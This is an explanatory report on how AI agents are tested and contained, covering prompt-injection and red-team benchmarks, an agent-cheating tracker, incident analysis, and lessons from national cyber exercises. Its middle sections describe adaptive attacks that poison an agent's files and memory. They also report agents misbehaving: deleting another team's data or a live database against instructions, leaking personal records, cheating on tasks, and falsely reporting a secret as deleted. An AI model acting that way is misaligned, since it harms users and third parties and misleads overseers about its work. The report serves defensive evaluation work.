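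A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In DTap, indirect attacks on an agent using GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model from OpenAI, succeeded only 28.5% of the time, less often than attacks on most of the other agents. But the agent also completed only 36.2% of its ordinary tasks, and it often failed to finish the attacker's work because it wasn't capable enough. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score, so testers need to report how well the agent does its normal job alongside how often attacks succeed.

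### The model and the software around it

Test results for a model aren't enough to tell an organization whether its agent is safe, because the harness the model runs in can also affect how often attacks succeed. Chen, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with 3,876 attack tasks and 2,806 ordinary ones in 14 areas of work, including customer service, finance and medicine. They ran GPT-5.2 in two harnesses, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. Direct attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time in the Agents SDK and 38.6% in OpenClaw, while indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% and 35.6% of the time. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks was only two points lower in OpenClaw.

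Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *OpenART Arena*. They paired 15 agent programs with five models and attacked each of the 75 configurations in simulated workplaces from 50 fields. Overall, 85.0% of attacks succeeded. Differences between the models accounted for 73.6% of the variation in success rates, and differences between the agent programs for 25.2%.

Much of the variation attributed to the agent programs probably reflects competence, since an agent that struggles with ordinary work is also harder to steer through a long attack. The model and the rate of success at ordinary tasks together explained 91.3% of the variation. Adding the agent program explained only another 7.6 percentage points.

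These shares depend heavily on which products the researchers compared. Attacks succeeded 59% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and 88% to 95% of the time against the other four models. Without Opus 4.8, the agent programs account for more than 80% of the variation. Most of that comes from a single program, Aider, which also completed the fewest ordinary tasks. The results are a good reason to test the exact combination of model and agent program that an organization uses, but they don't establish that the model generally matters three times as much as the agent program.

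An attack's chance of success also depends on which services the agent can access. In DTap, attacks through e-mail, chat and calendars worked more often than attacks through payment or travel services, where agents often ignored even obvious planted instructions. This puts the wholesaler at risk, because its support agent reads e-mail from strangers all day.

### Long tasks and delayed harm

Many earlier tests were very short. Chen, Wang and colleagues count two tool calls in a typical task from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for prompt injection, compared with 15 in a typical DTap task and 97 in a typical OpenART task. As well as rewriting instructions, the researchers' attacking program changes the files, tools or stored memories that the agent will come across, checks the result and tries again. The agent's task and the hidden rule for judging harm stay the same throughout.

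In the simplest scenarios, changing the surroundings worked about two or three percentage points more often than rewriting only the instruction. In the most complex ones, it worked about 17 points more often, so a short test would have missed most of the difference.

Harm also took many steps to appear. In the runs the researchers analyzed, the agent typically took 37 more actions after first using the altered material before it did anything unsafe. For example, an agent might check a file, find it safe, and still rely on that check long after the file had changed. At the pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, 37 actions would take about 14 minutes. Staff could intervene in that time, but only if they recognized a problem while each action still looked normal.

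The attacker in OpenART has more power than most real outsiders because it can alter an agent's instructions and long-term memory, but this does not fully explain its high success rate. When the researchers limited the attacker to the agent's working files, attacks on agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro still succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the full method. A disgruntled employee or a compromised supplier could plausibly have similar access to a shared folder.

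### Harm from ordinary requests

Suppose an employee asks an agent to e-mail this week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, finds the report, exports it and sends it. It has permission for every step, but if the listed contact is wrong, it sends an internal report to the wrong person outside the company. Jung and colleagues built X-AgentRed at Meta to look for failures of this kind.

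For each of the 914 tools, a language model lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm that change could do. The program links two tools when the effect of one can supply what the other needs. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share one. To generate a scenario, the program starts with a tool that could cause a particular harm and works backward through the links to form a chain. It then writes an innocent request and a situation in which following the chain could cause that harm. If the agent does harm, the program tries variations. If something blocks the agent partway, the program repairs the scenario and tries again.

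The researchers used X-AgentRed to generate 250 scenarios for each of four models, and 192 of the 1,000 ended in harm. The harmful path rate was 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. An older method, which asks a language model to think up harmful chains of tools, averaged 10.5%, compared with 19.2% for X-AgentRed. Agents used only 14% of the available tools with the older method, compared with 42% with X-AgentRed. Language models, like human planners, seem to return to what is familiar. Even with X-AgentRed, more than half the tools went unused in each agent's test.

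The differences between individual models are less certain than the decimals make them look. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the scenarios and the services' replies but was also one of the four models tested. Its low rate could partly reflect how it behaves in situations it wrote itself.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks without an attacker, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so in a real company the other team would have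 been the first to find out.

Of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testers repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so small differences could be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but according to Faisal its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the two Google models is far too large to be chance. A company that switches models, even within the same supplier's range, may get an agent that behaves very differently, so it should test again.

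Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in keeping them as customers. It publishes each model's results but keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

The rates from these four tests are not comparable with one another, because they count different things:

| Test | What makes the task hazardous | Do the testers adapt it to each agent? | What the rate is a share of | Lowest and highest rate |
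|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, indirect attacks | An outsider plants instructions in material or tools that the agent uses | No | Attacks | 17.7% to 55.7% |
| OpenART | An attacker changes the agent's surroundings round by round | Yes | Attacks | 38.2% to 100% |
| X-AgentRed | An innocent request leads through a risky chain of tools | Yes | Generated scenarios | 7.6% to 31.6% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | The task offers the agent a way to cheat | No | Runs | 0.8% to 62.8% |

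### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

Attacks can succeed far more often when testers adapt them to the agent. The best-known demonstration used a model that is now outdated. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, tested an agent with AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for the same agent, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

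An organization that had seen only the first figure would have thought its agent fairly safe. A fixed set of attacks can show that an agent is vulnerable, but a good score shows only that the agent resists those particular attacks. Scores also tend to improve as developers train their models against published attacks, whether or not the models get better at resisting new ones.

DTap has this limitation because Chen, Liu and colleagues developed their attacks against an agent using GPT-5.1, kept the ones that worked and replayed them against all the other agents. Indirect attacks succeeded only 17.7% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, the lowest rate in that part of the test. In OpenART, where the attacker adapted to each agent, 85.6% of attacks succeeded against the same pairing. OpenART's attacker also had more access and longer tasks, so adaptation explains only part of the difference.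 Still, two buyers who had each read only one of the papers could have formed almost opposite impressions of the same product.

Fixed sets of attacks are still better for some purposes. If every agent faces the same attacks, differences in the results come from the agents. An organization can also replay old attacks after each software update to check that a problem it fixed has stayed fixed. To find new problems, though, it needs people or programs that keep trying new attacks.

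Public competitions are one source of new attacks. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with UK AISI in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. In a competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

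### Two weeks with people in the simulation

All these tests use simulated users or fixed requests. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, came closer to a live exercise. They gave agents e-mail accounts, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands, and ran them on virtual machines separate from anyone's own computer. Six agents shared two chat servers with people and one another. Each had an owner in charge of it, but other people could write to it too. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

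In one case, someone other than an agent's owner told the agent a secret and later asked it to delete the e-mail containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail, so after some discussion and with that person's approval, it reset its own e-mail program, which cut the owner off from the agent's mail service. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner then found the e-mail still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

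Another agent refused when somebody asked for a Social Security number contained in an e-mail, but when the same person asked for the whole e-mail, the agent sent it with the number and bank and medical details included. In a third case, a stranger complained about a delay and claimed that time was short. The agent gave him a list of 124 e-mails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine.

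The researchers describe 11 cases of this kind, and five in which agents behaved safely, for example by refusing to help fake an e-mail. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They reasoned that one example is enough to prove a weakness exists, while proving an agent is safe takes a great deal of evidence. Because the 20 people taking part could try whatever they wanted, the study could also find failures that nobody had anticipated. It would be hard to write a program in advance to detect an agent that disables its own e-mail to protect a stranger's secret.

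This freedom makes the study difficult to repeat. The researchers could not rewind a conversation to see whether the agent would do the same again. The agents were also less independent than the set-up suggests, because scheduled tasks often failed to run and people started most of the actions. The cases are therefore better evidence of what agents will do when someone pushes them than of what they do when left alone.

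### The staff who are missing from the tests

An advocate of tabletop exercises could object that these tests examine the agent but not the organization. None of the four automated tests includes an employee who might notice the damage, doubt the agent's report or order the agent to stop. Jung and colleagues list failures of human oversight among the factors that can cause harm, but no human supervises the agents in their scenarios. The people in *Agents of Chaos* were researchers looking for problems, and a support lead with 60 customers waiting is in a very different position. The automated tests also examine agents one at a time, although *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread when agents see one another's work.

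The objection is correct, and it limits what the rates mean, because the test result is the same whether or not somebody at the wholesaler would catch the error. An attack that succeeded in the sandbox might do no harm in practice if somebody would spot a wrong address before the van left, but a single success could lead to days of wrong deliveries if everybody trusts the agent's reports.

But testers choose to leave the staff out, and an organization can include them. The simplest way is to base the tabletop exercise on the simulation. The wholesaler's engineers could run the support agent 150 times, pick the worst run and give its record to the facilitator. The injects would then contain the agent's actual edits, at the speed it made them, and whatever it reported about its work. If the worst run produced six wrong edits in an hour instead of 40 a minute, the planner would know to write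 a different exercise, probably one about noticing a slow problem.

A more demanding option is to have staff supervise the agent while it runs in the sandbox, which would be both an operations-based exercise and a red-team simulation. The support lead and the engineer would watch copies of their usual screens during an afternoon of simulated work. They would know that an attack might come, but not when or in what form. An observer would time how long they took to notice it and stop the agent. A tabletop exercise cannot measure the delay in noticing. The staff would probably be more alert than on a normal afternoon, and the agent might recognize that it was being tested.

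Cost is a more practical obstacle. Building DTap took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in AI model fees. Few organizations could afford to build anything similar. But DTap is open source, and the wholesaler needs only three simulated services and perhaps a dozen scenarios. It would still need engineers to copy its systems faithfully and someone to update the copies whenever the real systems changed. A small company without such people can hold a two-hour discussion next week, but it may have to rely on its software supplier to test its agent under attack.

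## The case for containment and learning from live incidents

A company that lacks the resources to test its agent thoroughly can still limit what the agent can damage. Supporters of containment think every organization should start with those limits. A planner has to imagine a failure before writing an exercise about it, and a tester has to create the conditions that bring it out, so both will miss some failures. Supporters would therefore restrict each agent's access, make its actions reversible, release it in stages and investigate whatever goes wrong.

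The argument rests on simple arithmetic. What an organization can expect to lose is a sum over all the ways its agents can fail:

expected loss = Σ (probability of the failure × damage it does)

Testing makes failures less likely if somebody thought to look for them, while limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage from many kinds of failure, including some that nobody foresaw. In the wholesaler's exercise, the support agent made 1,400 wrong edits, which would take 70 hours to repair. If the database accepted only 60 address changes an hour from the agent's account, the agent would reach the limit in 90 seconds, and staff could repair those edits in three hours. The limit works equally well against a faulty model, a malicious e-mail and a stolen credential, but it doesn't stop an agent that makes six wrong edits an hour.

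### Failures between agents

Failures that arise between agents are especially hard to stage, because they often appear unexpectedly and researchers struggle to demonstrate them in a laboratory. For example, a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars don't behave exactly as people do.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that failures between agents in organizations often need time to emerge, spread and grow. But it recommends more testing, in which all the agents are configured as they will be in use and interact in a sandbox over many rounds.

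The wholesaler could do this with its stock and pricing agents, and would probably find the spiral of price cuts and larger orders. It could not do the same with its suppliers' and customers' agents, which may change without notice. Containment has the advantage here because a minimum price and a maximum order size would limit the losses from a spiral whichever company's agents had started it.

### What six national cyber agencies recommend

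The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published on May 1, 2026 supports much of this view. The agencies want organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and considering whether a simpler solution would do.

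The agencies reason this way partly because they distrust current tests. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests cover only some of the conditions an agent meets at work. The agencies think these problems can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

Many of the recommendations limit how far a failure can spread. An agent should get credentials for powerful actions only when it needs them, and the system should check the agent's permission at each request, because a check made only at start-up can go out of date. High-risk agents should run in separate environments. An agent should stop and ask a person when it is unsure, and software should automatically reduce its permissions if it starts behaving strangely.

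The agencies also recommend releasing agents in stages. An organization would begin by giving an agent little access and supervising it closely, then expand that access as evidence accumulates and reduce it after failures. The wholesaler's agent might spend its first month drafting address changes for staff to approve, then make the changes itself for a few customers.

To plan for reversibility, an organization has to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. The wholesaler can reverse an address change if the database keeps the old address, but it can't easily recall a van, and it can't undo the disclosure of a care home's data to a stranger. The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

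One of their scenarios shows how an agent could destroy evidence that investigators need. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, because it has permission to write almost anywhere. The agencies recommend keeping agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

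The same agencies recommend sandboxes and red teams, so they see containment as an addition to testing. Their guidance is expert advice, and they don't report an experiment comparing organizations that did and didn't follow it.

### How investigators trace an incident to its causes

Learning from an incident starts with somebody reporting it and saving the evidence. Investigators then reconstruct what happened, ask what made each step possible, and recommend changes. The organization still has to make those changes, check that they work and tell others who might have the same problem.

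Safety investigators try to look beyond the last mistake. A classification system used in aviation has four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision, and the wider organization. If a tired pilot misreads an instrument, replacing the pilot doesn't fix the schedule that caused the tiredness. The six agencies recommend a related method called CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory). It is a companion to STPA, the hazard analysis that can supply scenarios for exercises, but it works backward from an incident.

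Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this approach to agents. They sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, the training methods, the standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job: an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or false or malicious information.
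- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The researchers use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most direct causes of the harm. The groups can overlap, and the researchers care less about putting a cause in the right group than about finding something to fix.

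GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small incident in Australia. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

A likely system factor is that the software around the model let the assistant act against another person's interests without first asking its user. A likely contextual factor is that the booking system accepted a change that ordinary customers should not be able to make. The cognitive error is harder to identify. The assistant may not have recognized that the entry it deleted was someone's place in the queue, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have recognized this and prioritized the booking anyway, which would be an error of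 decision-making.

Each explanation suggests a different fix. The assistant's developer could require approval for any action that affects someone else, and the gym could check who is allowed to change each entry. Clearer labels in the booking system might prevent a misunderstanding, but they would not help if the assistant had understood the entry.

To choose between the explanations, investigators would need the assistant's activity log, including the user's request, what the booking system returned and any written reasoning. The reasoning is useful but not conclusive, because a model's account doesn't always match how it reached its decision. Investigators would also need the exact version of the model, its settings and a history of recent changes to try to reproduce the incident.

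Outsiders rarely get all the information they need to analyze an incident. Ezell and colleagues tried their method for analyzing incidents on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious e-mail extract confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognize the hidden commands as malicious or had recognized them and obeyed. Even the developer may no longer have the records. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so the best evidence may be gone if an organization discovers a problem after six weeks. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether.

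### The Agent Incident Registry

A single investigation can't show whether other organizations have had the same failure. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Every record must include a source and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all.

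The registry counts a record as realized harm only if a real party suffered a consequence, and it separates these records from those in which somebody only showed that harm was possible. One example of realized harm is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. EchoLeak does not count as realized harm, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

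Autonomy has four levels, based on what the system did in the event rather than how its maker advertises it. An assistant responds to a user. An approval-gated copilot needs confirmation for important steps. A semi-autonomous agent takes several important steps alone within a user-assigned task, as the Replit agent did. A fully autonomous agent runs continuously with no one checking its actions as they happen.

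The causal role label identifies who or what acted. The AI system itself acted in 380 records and was the target in 69. In 36, a person acted on its output. In the remaining two, someone had only prompted it to respond.

How an event became public largely determines whether it involved realized harm:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
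| An agent or other AI system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Somebody reported a vulnerability to the supplier or public | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a failure | 86 | 3 |

These figures mostly reflect what people choose to publish. They can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. One research website supplied 75 of those records, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

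Because of the same problem, the registry provides little evidence for restricting autonomy, though there may still be good reasons to do so. Among those 336 records, the share with realized harm was 8% for both assistants and approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But many of the assistant records are vulnerabilities that researchers reported before any harm occurred. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

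The registry is more useful as a list of recurring failures. Those that involve no attacker include agents running destructive commands, agents publishing things nobody asked them to publish, and physical machines going out of control. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests. All of the tests rely on prompt injection, so none could reveal an agent that deletes a database unprompted. Testers could cover such cases by varying an agent's workload, permissions and recovery from errors without adding an attacker.

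### Victims and missing records

By the time an organization learns from a live incident, somebody has already been harmed, often a person who never agreed to take part. The gym customer lost a place to someone else's assistant, and in 2026 agents being tested broke into companies unconnected to the tests. An organization can hardly justify exposing its customers to a failure it could have found in a sandbox.

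Releasing an agent in stages reduces this harm but doesn't remove it. If the wholesaler's agent made a serious mistake once in 1,000 requests and handled 100 a week during a trial, the company would need about 2,995 requests, or 30 weeks, for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Few companies would wait that long. The trial's main benefit is that it exposes fewer customers to the mistake while staff work out what went wrong. A trial may also be too small to reveal a failure that depends on many agents interacting.

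The registry also lacks the data needed to show whether containment reduces harm. In 390 of its 487 records, the source has no information on how the safeguards performed. None of the records establishes what access the agent's tools had, and too few sources cover reversibility for Kumar and colleagues to analyze it. People also seldom publicize a safeguard that worked. Kumar and colleagues searched only in English, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

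Near-misses are even scarcer: only five of the 92 failures without an attacker caused no actual harm, presumably because an agent that almost deletes a database rarely makes the news. An organization can collect its own near-misses by keeping a record whenever a safeguard blocks an action, as when the wholesaler's database blocks a sixty-first address change that could have become an incident. The six agencies advise prioritizing reviews of cases in which a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action. Containment can thus supply some of the evidence that public reports lack, with little harm to customers.

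### What containment still has to rehearse

Limits and recovery plans can fail too. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches and rollback to restore "the last known safe state". Even if the wholesaler has both, the kill switch might stop the agent from accepting new work while 300 queued changes go through. The backup might restore the old addresses but also erase the morning's genuine orders. Staff could discover either problem during an incident, when it would add to the damage.

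Much of this calls for operations-based exercises. Engineers can stop a copy of the agent partway through a job, check whether anything keeps running, and restore a copy of the database while someone times them. The support team can spend an hour handling requests by hand, since switching off an agent is safe only if people can still do its work. Approvers also need practice, so an observer could slip one harmful request among 50 routine ones and see whether the approver notices.

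A tabletop exercise is a good way to practice decisions that software can't make, such as whether to restore the backup and lose genuine orders. The six agencies tell organizations to test their response plans and teams regularly. In advice that New Business reprinted, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says those plans should cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control.

The wholesaler can also rehearse the investigation. It could pick one of the agent's actions from six weeks ago and ask an engineer to explain it using only the records the company still has. If the supplier has already deleted the relevant log, the company can negotiate a longer retention period before a customer needs an answer.

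## What cyber and crisis exercises have revealed about coordination

Supporters of tabletop exercises expect them to expose confusion about who may decide, whom to call and who is responsible for what. Organizers of large cyber exercises have looked for the same problems for years, and some publish after-action reports. Their scenarios involved human attackers and ordinary software, so the findings are only indirect evidence about AI agents. But they come from real organizations whose staff had to work through a simulated incident together.

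### Three days of Cyber Storm IX

CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), one of the fullest accounts, reports findings from the latest of the agency's national exercises covered here. More than 2,200 people from over 200 organizations took part for three days in April 2024. They came from more than 100 companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, several US states and 11 other countries. Food and agriculture companies were the main victims in the scenario.

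Cyber Storm is a functional exercise, so players do more than talk. They stayed at their usual workplaces and followed their own procedures while a control cell at CISA's headquarters in Virginia ran the scenario. CISA planned the event for about 18 months and held three seminars and three tabletop exercises beforehand. The participating organizations volunteered and had plenty of notice, so companies that never hold exercises would probably do worse.

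In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes exploited mistakes customers had made in setting up their cloud services. The attackers could gain administrator access, move between systems and copy files. Employees of real cloud companies sat in a simulation cell, where players could ask them for help as they would during a real attack.

CISA drew its findings from observers' notes, questionnaires, debriefs and meetings after the exercise. It usually reports that "many" or "some" organizations had a problem and rarely gives a number, so the findings are good evidence that a problem occurred, but not of how common it was.

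### What customers expected of their cloud providers

The scenario centered on what cloud companies call the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the underlying infrastructure, and the customer secures what it puts there, including its settings, its data and usually its passwords and keys. Many customers misunderstood this. They were surprised that a provider can see very little of what is inside a customer's systems, and so can't say much about which data an attacker may have reached. A provider may also fail to warn a customer about an attack.

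Players also contacted the providers far less often than the organizers had expected. Those who did call asked about locked accounts, lost data and network connections. CISA takes the low number of calls as a sign that victims are slow to involve their provider. It also notes that many organizations had built their own teams and procedures for cloud incidents and may not have needed help, while others buy cloud services through a reseller and had no direct contact at the provider. CISA doesn't publish how many calls it expected or how many the providers received, so the exercise is weak evidence of a general reluctance to call. Companies still have good reason to check whom they would call in a cloud incident.

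Some organizations had not discovered a cloud incident by the time the exercise ended, so they could not have called for help with it, however good their contact lists were. A tabletop exercise would have concealed this problem. However, organizers decide when the clues arrive, and three days is a short time to find a careful intruder. Some players may have missed the clues, and others may have run out of time.

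Participants were also surprised by their contracts. Most had not examined their service level agreements, which set out how much help a provider owes its customer and how quickly, in depth before the exercise. Several organizations learned only during the exercise how long it could take to restore an account and what documents they would need to prove it was theirs. They also learned about the "break glass" process, an emergency way around the normal security controls for a customer who has lost access. The contracts already contained this information, but the exercise gave people a reason to read them.

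Cloud companies took part in the exercise and supplied some of the evidence, and CISA's account is fairly sympathetic to them. It stresses that they limit their own access to protect customers' privacy, but it repeats the criticism that some providers gave customers basic security logs only if they bought a premium package. A customer without those logs would have struggled to do its share of the work even if it had understood its role.

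### Who decides, and how people reach each other

Many organizations in Cyber Storm IX found that their staff did not know whom to contact about an incident, which caused confusion and delays. Some had no experienced person to lead the response or make executive decisions. Others depended on a single expert who was absent, or had new staff at the help desk, where problems tend to be reported first. Teams that had agreed on roles beforehand responded more easily, although they may also have been better organized in other ways.

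Coordinating with other organizations was even harder. Participants often couldn't identify the right person to contact, so sometimes the organizations never coordinated. People who already knew someone at their cloud provider or at a CISA regional office found it easier to get help. This supports running joint exercises, where people can meet before an incident.

Some organizations discovered during the simulated attack that their main communication channel no longer worked and that they had no backup on record. Others had a working channel but no rule about when to use it or what they could share. State governments and larger infrastructure companies in particular wanted an "out-of-band" channel, one that doesn't depend on the network under attack. If attackers control a company's e-mail, its staff can't safely use e-mail to plan how to remove them.

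### Technical and business staff out of step

Participants in Cyber Storm IX struggled to decide when to bring in lawyers, press officers and business leaders, and what to tell them. An engineer who calls them at the first alert may have nothing useful to say, but waiting until the facts are certain may leave them no time to prepare.

CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) describes the previous exercise, which ran for three days in March 2022 with more than 2,000 participants and over 2,650 prepared injects. The attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against both office networks and the industrial systems that run factories, trains and water plants. Many victims suffered damage to both but ran separate responses, because their plans treated the two kinds of system separately. Each team could follow its plan correctly without anyone knowing the total damage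 or deciding which systems to restore first.

As the attack spread, participants often did not know its extent and partly made up for this by reading simulated social media. Some said press coverage of other victims got their senior leaders involved sooner. An organization with a purely internal failure would have no such coverage to alert its leaders.

Real events kept some senior leaders away from the 2022 exercise. Their organizations briefed them separately, simulated their decisions or let deputies take over. CISA sensibly recommends that some leaders attend future exercises, but the absences gave deputies practice at making decisions.

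### Why reports arrive late

Organizations have reasons to delay telling the government about an attack. Participants in Cyber Storm IX said lawyers and senior managers restrict what staff may report, for fear of lawsuits and damage to the organization's reputation. Organizations also had too many places to report to. For example, an attack on a state's tax, health and transportation departments could require separate reports to several federal departments, each with its own requirements.

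Those who did report during the exercise received no follow-up and didn't know what the government would do with the information. They asked for a personal acknowledgment and a single place to report, and considered CISA the logical agency to run it. They may be right, but CISA wrote the report and would gain responsibility if the recommendation were adopted.

CISA and other federal agencies used a national scoring system to rate the simulated incident "High", but the interagency Cyber Response Group thought its size called for "Severe", the next level up. Some important agencies had too few staff to contribute to the score. Officials disagreed even with an established scale and a prepared scenario, so a company that first discusses severity during an incident probably won't settle it quickly.

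ENISA found that operators and national authorities cooperated efficiently on incident reports during *Cyber Europe 2024*, an exercise that concerned the energy sector. But the reports could give only limited information about effects in other countries, and coordination across borders needed more attention and resources.

### What recurred between 2022 and 2024

After both the 2022 and 2024 Cyber Storm exercises, CISA reported that organizations needed backup communication channels and clearer response plans, and that officials were slow to release sensitive information that companies could use. In 2022, participants complained that the national response plan did not fully explain how CISA and the FBI divide their responsibilities. In 2024, participants still found federal coordination hard to understand.

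The exercises also showed some progress. In 2022, for the first time in the series, events in the scenario led officials to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which coordinates the federal response to a major cyber incident. Agencies from five countries also produced a joint warning during play. But the 2024 exercise ended before players could see everything the group would do.

The scenarios and many of the participants differed, so the recurrence doesn't prove that particular organizations failed to learn. It could mean that new participants have the same gaps, or that these problems are hard to fix. CISA holds Cyber Storm every two years, which would put the next one in 2026. Findings from that exercise would be a better guide to current practice than those from either of the earlier ones.

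### The same problems in real emergencies

Exercises might create some of these difficulties themselves, since players must cope with unfamiliar software and invented organizations, so it helps to compare them with reports on real emergencies. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, analyzed 91 such reports from a US government database, 55 on the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009–2010 and 36 on hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Most came from state and local health departments.

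Two reviewers independently identified the problems in each report and sorted them into themes, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They focused on how agencies warned the public, shared information and coordinated the response. Six of the 91 reports covered none of these subjects.

The 32 reports contained 179 statements about coordination problems. Of these, 23% concerned confusion over roles and responsibilities, 17% concerned poor knowledge or use of the Incident Command System (the standard American structure for managing an emergency), and 14% concerned trouble compiling or using situation reports. Some agencies also failed to release responders from their everyday duties.

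Thirty-one reports contained 81 statements about information sharing. Of these, 31% were about difficulty communicating with outside partners. In one case, staff had no complete list of the health care providers they needed to inform. Another 25% were about keeping track of information, and the most common complaint among them was that people received too much information or received the same information repeatedly.

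These percentages are shares of the recorded problems, so they don't mean that 23% of agencies were confused about roles. An agency that described its problems at length counted for more than one that wrote a single line. Confusion over roles made up 26% of the coordination problems in the pandemic and 18% in the hurricanes, a difference that could easily be chance. The two kinds of emergency seem to have caused similar coordination problems, even though the flu outbreak lasted months and the hurricanes arrived in days.

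The overlap with Cyber Storm makes it unlikely that the exercises themselves created the problems they found. It also makes their general findings rather predictable. A company can guess that some employees won't know whom to call without spending 18 months planning an exercise. The exercise can identify those employees, the telephone number that no longer works and the manager who wrongly believes that somebody else is in charge. The company still has to fix these problems afterward.

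### What organizers leave out

After-action reports can also omit problems. More than 90% of the hurricane reports that Savoia and colleagues studied had no observations about warning the public, and it's hard to believe that the warnings caused so little difficulty. The researchers suggest that reports suffer from a shortage of staff and expertise, political concerns, and fear that state or federal officials will use them to hold agencies to account. Many reports lacked examples or analysis of causes. One agency's recommendation was to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan", with no description of what the plan should contain.

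CISA gave participants in the 2022 exercise a report with an annex for each working group. The public version omits the annexes, and all participants vetted it before release. That review could correct mistakes, but it also let organizations object to anything embarrassing. The 2022 and 2024 public reports still criticize the government, and the 2024 one acknowledges uncertainty about which CISA office should deal with foreign partners. The reports are probably more reliable about problems that many participants shared than about a serious failure at one organization.

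Some organizers publish much less. In October 2024, the Bank of England and its partners announced that they had rehearsed an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole British financial sector would have to shut down and restart. According to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), the exercise tested the Sector Response Framework, the industry's arrangement for responding together to a major disruption. Restarting a financial system requires coordination because one bank can't make payments to another that is still offline. But the announcement contains no findings, so other organizations can learn from it what to rehearse but not what went wrong. The Bank held similar tests in 2018 and 2022, as Taylor Wessing's *Bank of England announces completion of latest exercise* (2024) notes.

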